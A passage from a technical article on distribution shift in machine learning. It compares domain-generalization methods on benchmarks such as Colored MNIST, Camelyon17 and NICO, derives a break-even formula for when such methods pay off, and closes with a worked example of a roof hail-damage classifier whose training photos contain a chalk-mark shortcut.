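Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that a correlation which holds in aggregate is not spurious. If the next hospital resembles the last five, a feature that helped in all five will probably help again, and a developer has no reason to remove it. On this view, standard training's record on PACS or Terra Incognita suggests that it handles the shifts developers usually meet well.

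A correlation can be stable across hospitals and still be useless for the patients who still need a diagnosis. Stanford HAI describes a program that learned to recognize collapsed lungs from X-rays in which many patients already had a chest tube, the treatment for the condition. Suppose that in every hospital 80 of 100 patients with a collapsed lung have a tube. A program that looks for tubes finds those 80, while one that examines the lung finds 70. The first program does better in every test on a new hospital, but it misses all 20 patients who have not been treated.

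Both sides can therefore be right about different uses. Which side is right for a given use depends on how often a shortcut becomes less reliable than the true signal in the data or patients a developer cares about, and none of these studies measures that. Dong and colleagues offer some evidence that the usual benchmarks are narrow. They report that NICO++, a collection of 200,000 photographs with its own measures of shift, showed that earlier datasets cover only a small range of shifts.

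However, the misspecified benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because specialized methods would then win regularly on datasets where a shortcut does reverse. With training-domain selection, even the best method scored worse than guessing on the hospital records with the most extreme planted clue. Two comparisons from 2021 also support this conclusion.

### Comparisons across several kinds of shift

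Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, proposed measures for the two kinds of shift met earlier with CORAL, diversity shift and correlation shift. Let $z$ be a feature that does not determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ at test. $\mathcal{S}$ contains the values of $z$ that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

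Both $D_{\text{div}}$ and $D_{\text{cor}}$ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half of all digits are red and half green, and red goes with label 1 in 90% of training images but 10% of test images. For each color, the probability of each label differs by 0.8 between training and test, which sums to 1.6 over the two labels. Weighting by $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5}=0.5$, adding the two colors and halving gives $D_{\text{cor}}=0.8$, while $D_{\text{div}}=0$. If every test digit were blue instead, $D_{\text{div}}$ would be 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ would be 0. Ye and colleagues estimated a $D_{\text{cor}}$ of 0.67 for the first shift and a $D_{\text{div}}$ of 0.93 for a version of the second.

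The estimate comes from training a network to tell labelled training examples from labelled test examples. A developer without labelled test data cannot do this, so the measure is more useful for classifying benchmarks than for choosing a method in advance.

Ye and colleagues compared standard training with 15 specialized methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three dominated by correlation shift (Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO, a collection of animals and vehicles in different contexts). They chose settings using test-domain data on Colored MNIST and CelebA, and using separate validation domains on NICO.

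| Method | Average on four diversity-shift datasets | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 70.5 | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 72.1 ± 1.6 |
| RSC | 71.1 | 28.6 ± 1.5 | 85.9 ± 0.2 | 74.3 ± 1.9 |
| CORAL | 69.5 | 30.0 ± 0.5 | 86.3 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 1.0 |
| IRM | 70.3 | 60.2 ± 2.4 | 85.4 ± 1.2 | 73.3 ± 2.1 |
| V-REx | 70.0 | 56.3 ± 1.9 | 87.3 ± 0.2 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9 | 32.5 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 71.0 ± 0.4 |

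No method beat standard training on both groups of datasets. Ye and colleagues scored each method by counting the datasets where its accuracy was above or below standard training's error bar. RSC, MMD and SagNet beat standard training under diversity shift and trailed it under correlation shift, while V-REx and GroupDRO did the opposite. These scores exaggerate small differences. On PACS, standard training's error bar rounded to zero, so CORAL's 0.1-point lead counted as a win. The accuracies are more informative. IRM gained 30 points on Colored MNIST but lost 1.8 on CelebA, and its 1.2-point gain on NICO was uncertain, so correlation shift alone did not ensure that IRM beat standard training.

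Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, reached a more favorable verdict on the field with a wider range of methods. They trained more than 85,000 models, covering 19 methods on six image datasets, and built three shifts by controlling how often the label appeared with one other attribute:

- In a spurious correlation, label and attribute go together in training but are independent at test.
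- In low-data drift, some attribute values are rare in training.
- In unseen data shift, some attribute values never appear in training.

Several methods beat standard training, but the best one depended on the shift. CycleGAN, a network that learns to redraw an image with a different attribute value, did best under spurious correlation. Pretraining on ImageNet did best under low-data drift. Pretraining and simple image augmentation did best overall with unseen values, but on Camelyon17 pretraining did worse than augmentation and DANN, which trains features so that a second network cannot identify their domain. IRM, CORAL and the other domain generalization methods rarely did much better than simple augmentation.

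Results depended even on which attribute was the label. On a dataset of simple colored shapes, every method generalized perfectly when the label was color and the test shapes were new, but not when the label was shape and the colors were new. Randomly changing colors was essential on two artificial datasets but harmful on Camelyon17, although Gao and colleagues later made their largest gain there by varying only the tissue stains. Wiles and colleagues concluded that developers cannot tell from the dataset alone which method will be best, and recommended methods that can use knowledge of the shift.

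Later work has not produced a method that does best across kinds of shift either. Wang and Veitch (2022) observe in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* that notions of invariance generally contradict one another, and that none consistently improves results on real-world benchmarks. Researchers still distinguish diversity shift from correlation shift, for example in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

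### What the methods cost

A method that ignores a shortcut loses accuracy whenever the shortcut still works. Let $L$ be the loss if the shift does not happen and $G$ the gain if it does. The method pays off on average only if the probability of the shift exceeds

$$p^*=\frac{L}{L+G}.$$

| Method and data | Loss without the shift | Gain with the shift | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM on book reviews with code words | at most 11.7 | 55.5 | at most 17% |
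| IRM on Colored MNIST, 2019 | 16.6 | 49.8 | 25% |
| IRM on film reviews with an actor's name | 14.4 | 9.7 | 60% |

In the film reviews, the shift makes the name always misleading. The formula weights all errors equally. A method may be justified at a much lower probability when the error is a missed tumor, and at a higher one when it is a false alarm.

In these experiments, SWAD and targeted augmentation also raised in-distribution accuracy, so neither had a break-even point. That makes them safer choices for a developer who is unsure about the shift.

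Labelling the data a method needs can cost more than training the model. Domain labels are often free, since most organizations know which hospital or camera produced a file. GroupDRO requires labelling the shortcut in every training example, which costs more than labelling the small sets that last-layer retraining and GRIT use. Annotator profiles are a continuing cost because the model needs one for each new person.

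More computation doesn't reliably produce larger gains. SWAD and GroupDRO each need one training run, while DiWA used 20 and gained less than a point over SWAD.

A wrong assumption can also do harm where there is no shortcut to lose, as with CORAL on Camelyon17 and GroupDRO on DomainNet.

### Questions to answer before choosing a method

Suppose an insurer wants a program that finds hail damage in photographs of roofs. It has 6,000 photographs taken by inspectors from three regional offices, and half show damage. Inspectors drew a chalk circle on 90% of the damaged roofs and 2% of the undamaged ones. The insurer now wants to accept photographs from homeowners, who don't use chalk.

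1. Would an expert give the same input the same label in every domain? If one office calls a dented shingle damaged and another doesn't, the program needs to know which office's standard applies. Here, assume that all three use the same standard, so a description of the domain is unnecessary.

2. Which features predict the label only because of how someone collected the data? The obvious one is chalk. A rule that looks only for circles is right on 94% of the inspectors' photographs.

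3. How reliable will that feature be in the new domain, compared with the true signal? Without chalk, the rule calls every roof undamaged and finds no damage at all. If a program that examines the shingles is right 85% of the time, it is clearly the better choice for homeowners. If the insurer were only opening a fourth office with the same habits, the rule that uses chalk would be better by nine points.

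4. Can the developer change the feature without changing the label? Software could paint out the circles on damaged roofs and draw circles on undamaged ones, and standard training could then use the edited photographs. The developer should also paint over random patches of undamaged roofs. Otherwise the traces of the editing would become a new shortcut.

5. If editing fails, how many training examples contradict the shortcut? There are 300 damaged roofs without chalk and 60 undamaged roofs with it. That is enough to retrain the last layer on 240 photographs, 60 from each combination, once someone has recorded which roofs have chalk. If every damaged roof had a circle and no other roof did, neither balancing nor GroupDRO could help. An invariance penalty needs no chalk labels, but it would have something to work with only if the offices used chalk at different rates.

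6. Which labelled data can decide between the candidates? A random sample of the inspectors' photographs would favor the program that uses chalk. Suppose the insurer collects 200 labelled photographs from homeowners, uses 100 to choose settings and keeps 100 for the final comparison. An accuracy of 80% on 100 photographs has a standard error of four points. This is enough to reject a program that finds no damage, but not to rank two methods that differ by three points.

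The insurer should run the same comparison for standard training with a strong pretrained network and averaged weights, tuned on the same 100 photographs. If training on the edited photographs doesn't beat that baseline by more than the margin of error, the cheaper baseline is the reasonable choice until more homeowners' photographs arrive.
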